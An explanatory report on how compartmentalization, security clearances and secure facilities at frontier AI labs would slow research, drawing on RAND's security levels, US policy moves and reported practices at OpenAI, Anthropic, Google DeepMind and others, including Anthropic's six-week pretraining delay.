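# Research-speed costs of compartmentalizing a frontier AI lab

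## What is a compartmentalized AI lab, and who wants one?

A compartmentalized AI lab is a developer of advanced AI models that lets each employee see only some of its knowledge. The practice comes from military and intelligence work, where it is usually combined with security clearances and guarded buildings. Since 2024, several writers, think tanks and US officials have proposed that frontier AI companies adopt some or all of these measures, chiefly to stop China from stealing what they learn. Critics reply that researchers learn from one another, so limiting what they can share slows their work.

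### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training means running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the newest training runs at close to $1 billion. Researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth including in such a run. They test changes on a small model and include the ones that help in the next large run.

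A lab's lead is how many months it is ahead of a given rival, and people measure it in either calendar time or research progress. In calendar time, a rival that can do in October what the lab could do in January is nine months behind. In research progress, the lead is the amount of work separating the lab from its rival, expressed as months at the lab's ordinary pace. The two measures can differ because a lab that works at half speed for a year adds only six months of research progress.

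Better methods make up a large part of any lead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival that obtains a year's worth of methods without developing them has, in effect, tripled its computing power.

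### A file and an idea

Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. For a frontier model, they fill terabytes. Anyone with the file and the machines to run it has a working model without doing any research. But a security team can guard the file, because it sits on a known set of servers and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a small one. RAND also points out that most people who use a model never need to read its weights and can work through an interface that resists copying. The model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is much harder to protect, because more people need it and an engineer can memorize it.

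The architecture is one example of an algorithmic insight, a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Other examples are a way of cleaning training data and a trick for serving answers at lower cost. Insights sit in code, documents, chat threads and people's heads. Some are large, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at their workshop thought an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

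A thief who steals weights also gets only one model, which will become outdated, whereas a thief who steals an insight can use it in every model they train afterwards. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that learned of it before publication could have made every later model of its own more usable. But an insight does little for someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it.

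A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without breaking into the lab's computers, by training a weaker model on that model's outputs (distillation).

### Compartments, clearances and secure rooms

Compartmentalization follows the need-to-know rule, under which people get information only if their current task requires it. Being senior is not enough, and neither is the chance that the information might prove useful. In a strictly compartmentalized AI lab, an engineer who prepares training data might know the data recipe but nothing about the model it will train, and the colleague who designs the model might know nothing about the recipe, so a spy who recruited one of them would not learn what the other knows.

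A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets. Investigators check criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and give some applicants a polygraph test. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the standard check can take months or years. People with clearances remain under scrutiny. After Edward Snowden leaked files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, the agency began to monitor its staff for abnormal behaviour and to require two people to approve high-risk tasks.

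A secure facility is a building or room officially accredited for secret work, with controlled entry and no uncontrolled devices or networks. The American version is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). SCIFs tend to have thick concrete walls to guard against eavesdropping and armed guards at the door. Their computers are "air-gapped", meaning they are not connected to outside networks. Phones, USB drives and even fitness trackers stay outside.

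Lockdown means using clearances, compartments and secure facilities together. A lab can adopt one without the others, and the proposals differ a good deal in how much they would require.

### The case for lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the full set of measures in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument rests on the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, might arrive around 2027, and that the stronger systems to follow would decide military competition between states. If so, the labs hold the most important defence secrets in the United States, but he judged their security to be about as good as a random startup's.

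He wants to protect both weights and insights, but thinks weights will matter most later. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much, whereas stealing a model that could do AI research by itself would let China automate its own research immediately and erase any American lead. Insights need protection years earlier, because labs work out the methods for AGI well before they train it. He estimated that American labs could build an edge in methods worth ten to a hundred times more computing power if they kept those methods to themselves. By comparison, he estimated that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

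Aschenbrenner's evidence that labs leak is part court record and part hearsay. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had pasted code into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them without being caught immediately. Friends told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone credited on the paper describing Google's Gemini. He also says that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams, and that some of them discussed them at San Francisco parties.

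He still thinks the secrets can be protected. Probably only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. A lab could vet, separate and monitor those dozens. He notes that quantitative trading firms manage to keep similar secrets, even though an hour's conversation could give away their advantage.

Aschenbrenner asks for far more than trading firms do. All research staff would work in a SCIF, hold clearances, take regular integrity tests, live with constant monitoring and give up much of their freedom to leave. Information would be rigidly siloed, and nobody could run code without sign-off from several people. The data centres, both for training models and for serving them, would have no outside connections and would be guarded as heavily as a secure military base. He does not believe private companies can do this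 alone. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority.

He also answers the objection about speed. If security slows a lab's research by 10%, a lab that accepts this alone may lose to its American competitors, which is why he calls the matter a tragedy of the commons. But he argues that the country is plainly better off with labs that work at 90% speed and keep their results than with labs whose results all go straight to China. He adds that tightening security gradually would hurt less than a crackdown at the last minute, and that preventing leaks could preserve a lead of one or two years, rather than the one or two months that might otherwise remain, giving time to make very powerful systems safe. However, the 10% is an assumption, not a measurement, and the argument compares a country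 that leaks everything at once with one that leaks nothing.

### How strong an attacker?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, offers a scale for such demands. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each a set of measures against a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and level 2 a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 should stop a criminal group of about ten people with $1 million, or a disloyal employee. Level 4 should stop a state's standard operation, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. Level 5 should stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

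Level 5 is less drastic than Aschenbrenner's programme. Nevo told AI Frontiers that it does not put a whole organisation in a SCIF, since most work in a lab needs no direct access to the full weights, and only small groups would work under the strictest rules. That reasoning applies to weights, which are stored as a file. According to the 2026 RAND report, which sets out matching levels for insights, protecting insights is likely to conflict more sharply with productivity because they are scattered across people, conversations and documents.

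### Where the US government stands

Proposals in Washington have mostly stopped well short of lockdown. In June 2025 Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill for an NSA "AI Security Playbook". According to Congress.wiki's summary (2025), the agency would identify weak points at the leading developers and the assets whose theft would do the most harm, including weights and core insights. It would also outline how the government might build its own highly secure AI systems. Outside government, AI Frontiers suggested in August 2025 that clearances for key staff might be appropriate at companies whose models bear on national security. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, calls for security standards in AI development at frontier companies.

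Congress settled for something milder in the defence act of December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states, and any collaboration with companies on it is voluntary. Section 1513 goes further, but only for AI that the Pentagon acquires. It calls for a framework of physical and cyber security standards, which must address insider threats, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the section as covering weights, source code and the methods used to develop the system, in *CMMC for AI?*.

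The Trump administration has focused on what labs release. A mid-2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day review before launch. It gave the government no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published.

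The closest thing to an official demand for cleared researchers came in December 2026, when Reuters reported, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that the NSA was considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research. The agency also wanted to see significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at its request, after telling officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who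 would enforce them. The reported proposals concern code-breaking, not a lab's everyday work on better models.

### The worry about a divided lab

A researcher who cannot see another team's results may repeat an experiment that has already failed, or build on a mistake that the other team could have caught. One of Aschenbrenner's examples shows how this can happen. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, found that graphite might be suitable for slowing neutrons in a chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him until he agreed not to publish. Early the next year Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work. The German bomb project had no other figure to check his against and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. He presents this as a success for secrecy, and against a rival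 it was, but compartmentalizing a lab puts its own researchers in Bothe's position, without the results they need to catch an error.

A lab that locks down may also lose some of its people. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. Many others might never get a security clearance, since by some counts nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China.

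The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether strong security was worth its drawbacks. They generally did not dispute that it was needed or that the drawbacks would be large.

The answer depends on two quantities, the slowdown and the leakage prevented. The slowdown is the fraction of research speed that a lab loses because of its secrecy measures. A leak is any unintended transfer of an insight or model weights to a rival, whether by theft, talk, departing staff or copying from outputs. The leakage prevented depends on how much leakage the measures stop and for how long. Guarding an insight adds little to this quantity if the rival would have found it independently a few weeks later.

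## What would each level of secrecy change in a researcher's work?

The most detailed plan for a locked-down lab is the set of five insight security levels (ISLs) that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published at RAND in July 2026. Each level lists measures against one of the five classes of attacker on RAND's earlier scale for securing model weights, and also includes every measure from the levels below it. A lab can mix levels. It might guard its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, or keep the strictest rules for a handful of insights.

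To show how the levels work, the report follows one request through an imaginary company called FrontierOrg. Its training-process team has found a combination of techniques and settings, or "recipe", that trains a model to a given ability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen's data-curation team is deciding what data to prioritize next, and she needs to know how the recipe's reduction in computing power depends on the mix of training data.

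### Levels 1 and 2: asking first

At a company with no compartments and little security, Chen sends a Slack message to a colleague on the training team. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, the settings, and the internal analysis that produced them into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads the recipe to her laptop. The exchange takes two people and a message or two. But anyone who breaks into one of those employees' accounts could get a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, and the company cannot tell how many copies exist.

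Level 1 is ordinary corporate security: logins that need more than a password, encrypted and logged messaging, and software that detects intruders. Chen's work hardly changes. She messages her colleague on the company's platform, then opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe. An intruder who took over any employee's account could read the recipe too.

At level 2, Chen can no longer open the repository. The company has adopted need-to-know as a habit, which managers enforce without codewords or formal compartments. Chen asks her manager for access, and her manager asks the head of the training team, who decides that she doesn't need the recipe itself and sends a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data. Someone who takes over Chen's account now gets only her team's files and that summary.

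Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as good practice that imposes little burden, which seems right for most of the measures. But the move to level 2 also takes the most information away from Chen. Below level 2 she can read the recipe and the analysis behind it, but from level 2 up she gets only an answer to the question she asked. If the analysis contains something about data that she didn't think to ask about, she depends on the other team's lead to notice that it matters to her. The higher levels mostly add people and procedures she has to go through to get a similar summary.

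### Level 3: codewords and access lists

At Level 3, the company formalizes this habit. It writes down its compartments, gives each one a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and keeps a list of the people who may enter. The training team becomes ALPINE, for example, and the data team becomes SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, and the company treats the key to the codewords as sensitive too. Login systems enforce the lists, labels on files stop people from saving them in unapproved places, and monitoring software records what passes from one compartment to another.

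Chen never sees an ALPINE file. ALPINE's owner has to authorize the transfer, and then a researcher with access to ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel with a tag showing where it came from and how sensitive it is. Because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the monitoring system raises an alert.

The alert is meant to catch a spy, who would have to request material from one compartment after another. An honest researcher whose work draws on several teams would make much the same requests and could also trigger it. Someone has to look into each alert, and researchers may learn to ask fewer questions.

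### Level 4: separate keys and two signatures

At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system stops even an administrator in one compartment from reading files in another. Two authorized ALPINE staff must approve Chen's request. The summary carries a hidden marker unique to its recipient. A hardened transfer system, which no single person controls, re-encrypts the summary from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's. An intruder with full control of every SUMMIT server would learn nothing about ALPINE beyond the summary. If the summary turned up at a competitor, the marker would identify the transfer, recipient and date.

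Any document Chen writes that draws on the summary inherits its export restrictions, so a plan for the next data set may be harder to share than the data team's earlier plans were.

Level 4 also includes "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of a training recipe, a parameter setting or an internal document. The company gives different versions to different people or teams and watches for them to appear outside the company. It would have to keep the altered versions out of its own experiments, or its researchers would build on false numbers.

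### Level 5: separate buildings and separate people

ALPINE and SUMMIT now work in separate, shielded buildings with no network between them. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone moving between them first goes through a formal review and a cooling-off period.

Chen does not know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her request to an administrative office, whose staff may handle the routing details but not the technical content. Inside ALPINE, two researchers prepare a summary together and a security officer reviews it. Two people then hand it over on a removable drive at a designated point, and staff wipe the drive afterwards. Her question involves at least four people besides Chen, and if the summary is unclear, her follow-up presumably takes the same route.

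An attacker's work now grows with the number of compartments, because each one needs its own operation and a recruited insider can betray only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the staffing rule especially hinders AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. They also say that a lab at level 5 should make no exceptions to its strictest rules, even when systems are down.

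The example gives no times for these steps. The transfer office might answer Chen the same afternoon if it is well staffed, or take weeks if it isn't, so the slowdown depends heavily on staffing.

### The rules for an ordinary day

Researchers spend most of their day on work that does not involve asking other teams for their secrets. The measures that would affect this work begin at level 3, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable.

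| Part of the work | Added at level 3 | Added at level 4 | Added at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and phones | Company machines only; no USB drives; limits on copying and screenshots | No personal electronics in designated research areas | – |
| Networks | Access only to approved outside websites from machines used for insights | No Wi-Fi; no internet connection for the most sensitive production systems | Complete network isolation for the most protected insights |
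| Software | Review of every outside component; frozen versions | No AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors | Mathematically verified system software for the most sensitive workloads |
| Remote work | No personal devices, even over a secure connection | Approved fixed locations only | None |
| Travel | – | Prior approval, especially for high-risk destinations | Senior approval for high-risk trips, with outright bans for some roles; possibly housing on site |
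| Talk and publication | A nondisclosure agreement for each compartment | Review of papers, blog posts and social media; soundproof rooms for the most sensitive talks | No discussion outside approved areas |
| Personal scrutiny | Background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour | Disclosure of relationships; compulsory holidays; searches on leaving | A government clearance or an equivalent check |

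Some of these rules would slow research more than others. A ban on Wi-Fi is a small nuisance if every desk has a cable. Reviewing outside software could be a bigger one, since most AI development uses open-source components and a researcher who wants to try a new library would first have to wait for someone to inspect it.

The ban on outside coding assistants would hurt a small company more than a frontier lab, which can run its own model on its own machines. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one compartment's material to another. A lab could prevent this by giving each compartment its own assistant, but Chen's assistant would then have no more information about ALPINE than she has.

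Surveillance may also affect how people work together. At level 4, a security team combines building-entry logs, travel records, unusual meetings and message contents, and looks into departures from the normal pattern. A researcher who starts spending time with an unfamiliar team could be spying or starting a useful collaboration.

### Who set the levels

The levels rest on expert judgment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten who attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets on which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which measures would stop them, and eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews. The researchers turned the yes-or-no ratings of attacks and measures into five-point scores, then subtracted one set from the other to find levels that looked too weak or too strong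 for their attackers. They adjusted the lists accordingly and asked for comments on the draft, including from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

This is a reasonable way to find gaps in a list of defences but a poor way to estimate a slowdown, because the worksheets covered only attacks and defences, and nobody measured lost productivity. The participants were mostly security specialists, including four in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in attacks that use human sources and three in hardware security. Only one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The prediction that levels 4 and 5 would fundamentally reshape a lab is therefore largely security specialists' view of how researchers work. They may well be right, but readers cannot convert that prediction into a percentage slowdown. The protection each level would provide is also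 a judgment, since the study did not test a lab at any of the five levels.

The experts largely agreed on what belongs in levels 1 and 2. They also agreed that protecting insights requires elaborate compartments, and that insiders and foreign agents who recruit or befriend staff are among the main dangers.

Participants disagreed about physical security. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielding and special buildings were necessary or worth the money. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these measures were essential for defending against a state. Whether they are needed matters a good deal for the cost, because they account for much of the difference between level 3 and levels 4 and 5.

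Measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or culture were the most controversial. Neither side generally denied that protection was needed or that it had these drawbacks, so they argued about whether the protection justified them in a particular organization. It is hard to see how they could have settled this without an estimate of either the slowdown or the leakage prevented.

### Waiting for a clearance

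A lab cannot move to the highest level of secrecy quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some measures to need government help and years of preparation, and clearances are the easiest of these to quantify. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations, and a private lab's staff would most likely apply as contractors. According to ClearanceJobs, a site for people who hold clearances, DCSA's latest averages for contractors are 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance (20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide) and 197 days for Secret.

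That is eight months, roughly the time in which better methods have historically halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance. A new hire who waited that long for access would join a project that had changed considerably. Someone who stayed for three years would have spent more than a fifth of that time waiting, unless the lab had useful work for them outside the compartment.

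Government-wide figures look better. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, puts the early 2026 average for the tier that includes Top Secret at 148 days, against a target of 75. Czyz's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the Top Secret average a year earlier at 206 days. But these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They also include so many military recruits that they are a poor guide for contractors, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. GAO has also found the official timing data too unreliable for proper oversight. A fair reading of the current figures is five to eight months, with the upper end more likely for an AI lab.

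The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, though the estimate relies on incomplete returns from agencies. Preliminary decisions for high-risk posts take about 24 days. However, permission to start a job does not by itself give access to its secrets. ClearanceJobs notes that a contractor needs a favourable eligibility decision before taking a classified post.

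Access to a SCIF's most sensitive material can take even longer, because a person with a Top Secret clearance must also be nominated and briefed for that particular category of information. The minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, record more than a year of complaints about this step. They also include a rare estimate of what such delays cost. A Defense Department official said that an Air Force pilot scheme had cut processing times by 60 to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. That sum covers many contractors and isn't specific to research, but it shows that paperwork alone can waste a lot of skilled labour.

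The head of the Pentagon's hearings and appeals office told the same committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This should not reassure an AI lab too much, because the figure leaves out people who never apply, including those who are ineligible or would rather work elsewhere.

The delay for existing staff is mostly a one-time problem, and a lab could avoid much of it by applying for clearances well before it imposes any restrictions. The delay would recur with new recruits for as long as the rules remained in force.

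### Building the rooms

At level 5, the buildings that house the most valuable insights must meet the government's standard for SCIFs. Published prices come from industry sources and vary. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, puts the price at around $500 per square foot for large facilities and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000.

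If a lab allowed 150 square feet for each of 1,000 researchers, at $500 to $1,000 per square foot, the space would cost $75 million to $150 million, excluding guards, computers and any work on data centres. That is at most about 15% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, so a frontier lab could afford it. Dividing the space into several isolated buildings would cost more but would still be affordable.

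A finished SCIF can't be used until a government official accredits it, a process that involves design reviews, inspections and tests. Christopher Stolkey, an industry member of NISPPAC, said in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. He was speaking for companies that want faster accreditation, and the government did not offer its own figure. The computers inside also need approval, which DCSA reported took an average of 64 days.

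A lab may not have to build its own classified systems. A pilot scheme lets small contractors and universities rent space on a provider's systems. But a shared facility designed for small contractors is unlikely to have the enormous computing power needed to train frontier models.

### Researchers who cannot be cleared

Waiting would not help staff who are not US citizens, because they do not qualify for a clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The most they can get is a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret, covers a single project and lapses when the project ends. To get one, the employer needs an endorsement from the government official responsible for the contract, an approved plan for controlling the technology, and either an export licence or an official decision that the information may be disclosed to the person. This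 might work for one irreplaceable specialist, but it would be clumsy for a research team whose members move between projects every few months.

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. They also allow an equivalent check in place of a government clearance, so a private lab could in principle vet a Canadian or Indian researcher to a similar standard and give them access, as long as the government had not classified the work.

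How much research a lab would lose under a citizenship rule depends on how many of its researchers are foreign nationals, and no official figure gives that number. The estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China can't be used instead, because some of those people have since become US citizens and others have never worked for an American lab. It also leaves out everyone from India, Europe and elsewhere. A lab would need to count its own staff by citizenship on each team, because an average can hide the worst losses. If three of the five people who understand a training method are foreign nationals, the rule would immediately remove most of the lab's expertise in that method, even if the lab employed few foreigners overall.

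## What have AI labs already locked down, and what has it cost them?

Frontier labs have already adopted some measures from the lower security levels. They limit who can reach model weights, restrict some projects to approved staff and publish less than they used to. No lab has published a figure for how much these rules slow its research. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, which have reason to advertise their security, or from current and former employees, some of whom talk to reporters because they are frustrated by the rules.

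### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI described some of its controls in a June 2024 post on its research infrastructure. Employees request access through an internal service, which sends each request to the right approver and can grant access for a limited time. Access to stored weights requires approval from more than one person. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow permissions to people who might otherwise have asked for broad ones. Software like this could remove much of the waiting from a level 2 system, though someone still has to decide whether a colleague needs the information.

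In July 2025, the Financial Times reported a stricter practice called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. The newspaper also described offline computers for valuable technology, fingerprint scanners, and a rule blocking internet connections unless they had been approved. These measures resemble parts of RAND's levels 3 and 4.

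One person told the newspaper that the tents were very tight at first and people had either everything or nothing. The company later let in more of the staff who needed particular details. The early version sounds worse for research than level 2 of RAND's plan, in which Dr. Chen at least gets a summary.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped launch its coding agent, Codex, described a looser company in an essay that same month. He couldn't tell people in detail what he was working on, and the company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. But he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone announced it internally. Staff also moved easily between teams. When the Codex team asked for experienced ChatGPT engineers shortly before launching Codex, two arrived the next day.

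Both accounts can be true if the tents covered a few research projects but not most product work. French-Owen worked on a product, so his essay is weak evidence about how OpenAI treated its training methods.

He also saw a good deal of duplicated work, including, by his count, three or four prototypes of Codex before the company settled on one. He attributed this to a culture he mostly liked, in which people start projects without asking permission. Critics expect duplication to be one of the main drawbacks of compartments, but to measure how much compartments add, a lab would have to know how much duplication it had without them.

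### Anthropic's compute multipliers

In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest public description of a lab dividing up its insights. He said that Anthropic called its efficiency gains "compute multipliers" and limited knowledge of each one to the people who needed it. Very few people could therefore leak all of them, although more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells divide what they know.

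Anthropic's restriction is compartmentalization in the strict sense, and the lab went on to build some of the world's strongest models. This suggests a lab can restrict its most valuable methods and remain at the frontier. But Anthropic might have moved faster without the restriction, and Amodei did not estimate how much, if at all, it slowed research.

Anthropic's published security measures mostly protect weights. The standard it announced in May 2025 has more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of permitted software for company machines, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Those transfer limits would hardly slow a researcher sending a colleague code or a chart, or a spy sending out a training method in a few paragraphs. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop the most capable states or its most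 sophisticated insiders.

### Publishing less

Google DeepMind's best-documented change limits what it shares with outsiders. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

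An embargo leaves colleagues free to talk to each other, so it should slow the lab's own work less than a compartment would. It probably hurts the lab most in recruitment, because researchers build their reputations on publications. A former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could kill a researcher's career. More generally, Google warned in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, that stronger protections may slow innovation, but it did not estimate by how much.

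For years Meta published its methods and released its weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. That October The Information reported that Meta had added another review before its research group FAIR could publish, which upset some staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to newer models. A lab that does this has to guard its weights only while they are ahead of its rivals', but the release gives little evidence of how xAI handles its training methods.

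Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the most secretive of the well-known labs. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks radio signals, before entering the office. The company also discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn. At the time, it had about 20 staff and no product. A group that small can keep outsiders away without compartmentalizing its own staff, so secrecy may slow its research much less than it would at a lab with thousands of employees.

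### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest case of a lab giving up research time for security is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is not good enough.

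*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. They come mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that build and run the models. Several are among the most senior people in capabilities research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

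If 100 of the Anthropic staff who moved from model development to security and alignment stay there for a year, model development loses 100 person-years of skilled work. Anthropic has not said how many went to each, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of that loss is due to security.

Constantin reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company is also setting up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running sensitive models, and replacing outside software with its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026) notes that the replacement software is meant to make weights harder to steal. Fixing a flaw is mostly one-time work, but Anthropic will have to maintain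 its own software for as long as it uses it.

Of the announced measures, only the restricted clusters look much like compartments, and even they may only keep most staff away from the weights. None of the measures stops one research team from learning what another has found, so the six weeks can't be used to estimate how much compartments slow research. A lab could also build strict compartments without delaying a training run at all.

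#### How much is six weeks?

Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Losing the full six weeks would cut a lead of that size by 12 to 23%. Anthropic should lose less than that, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei expects it to recover some of the delay, "but far from all", as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

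An outside estimate is far lower. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. The median was two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is presumably so short because research continues in the meantime, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

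Lifland and Amodei are measuring different things. A delay of several weeks matters to customers and competitors, who care when the next model arrives. Lifland is asking when AI will reach certain abilities some way in the future, and one late training run changes that date very little. Lifland's measure is closer to the right one for a lab's lead in research progress, but a figure of two or three days depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody can yet check against a finished case.

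In the same forecast, Lifland predicts a larger slowdown from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models. Lifland predicts that keeping this up throughout a rapid acceleration of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

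The waiting period is a safety measure, but it withholds a tool from researchers, as some secrecy rules would. Anthropic has already limited employees' use of another model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. If models do a large share of a lab's research, rules about who may use which model could slow that research more than rules about who may read which document. A level 4 lab that gave each compartment its own assistant, with no knowledge of the others, would take that risk.

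A week of work also produces more research progress than it used to. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News reported that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as the company made in 12 weeks the year before.

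Some outsiders doubt that the delay sets Anthropic back much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed to the staff transfers as evidence that the company was making real sacrifices. The transfers are the better evidence, since a lab gains little from moving senior researchers off model development just for show. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

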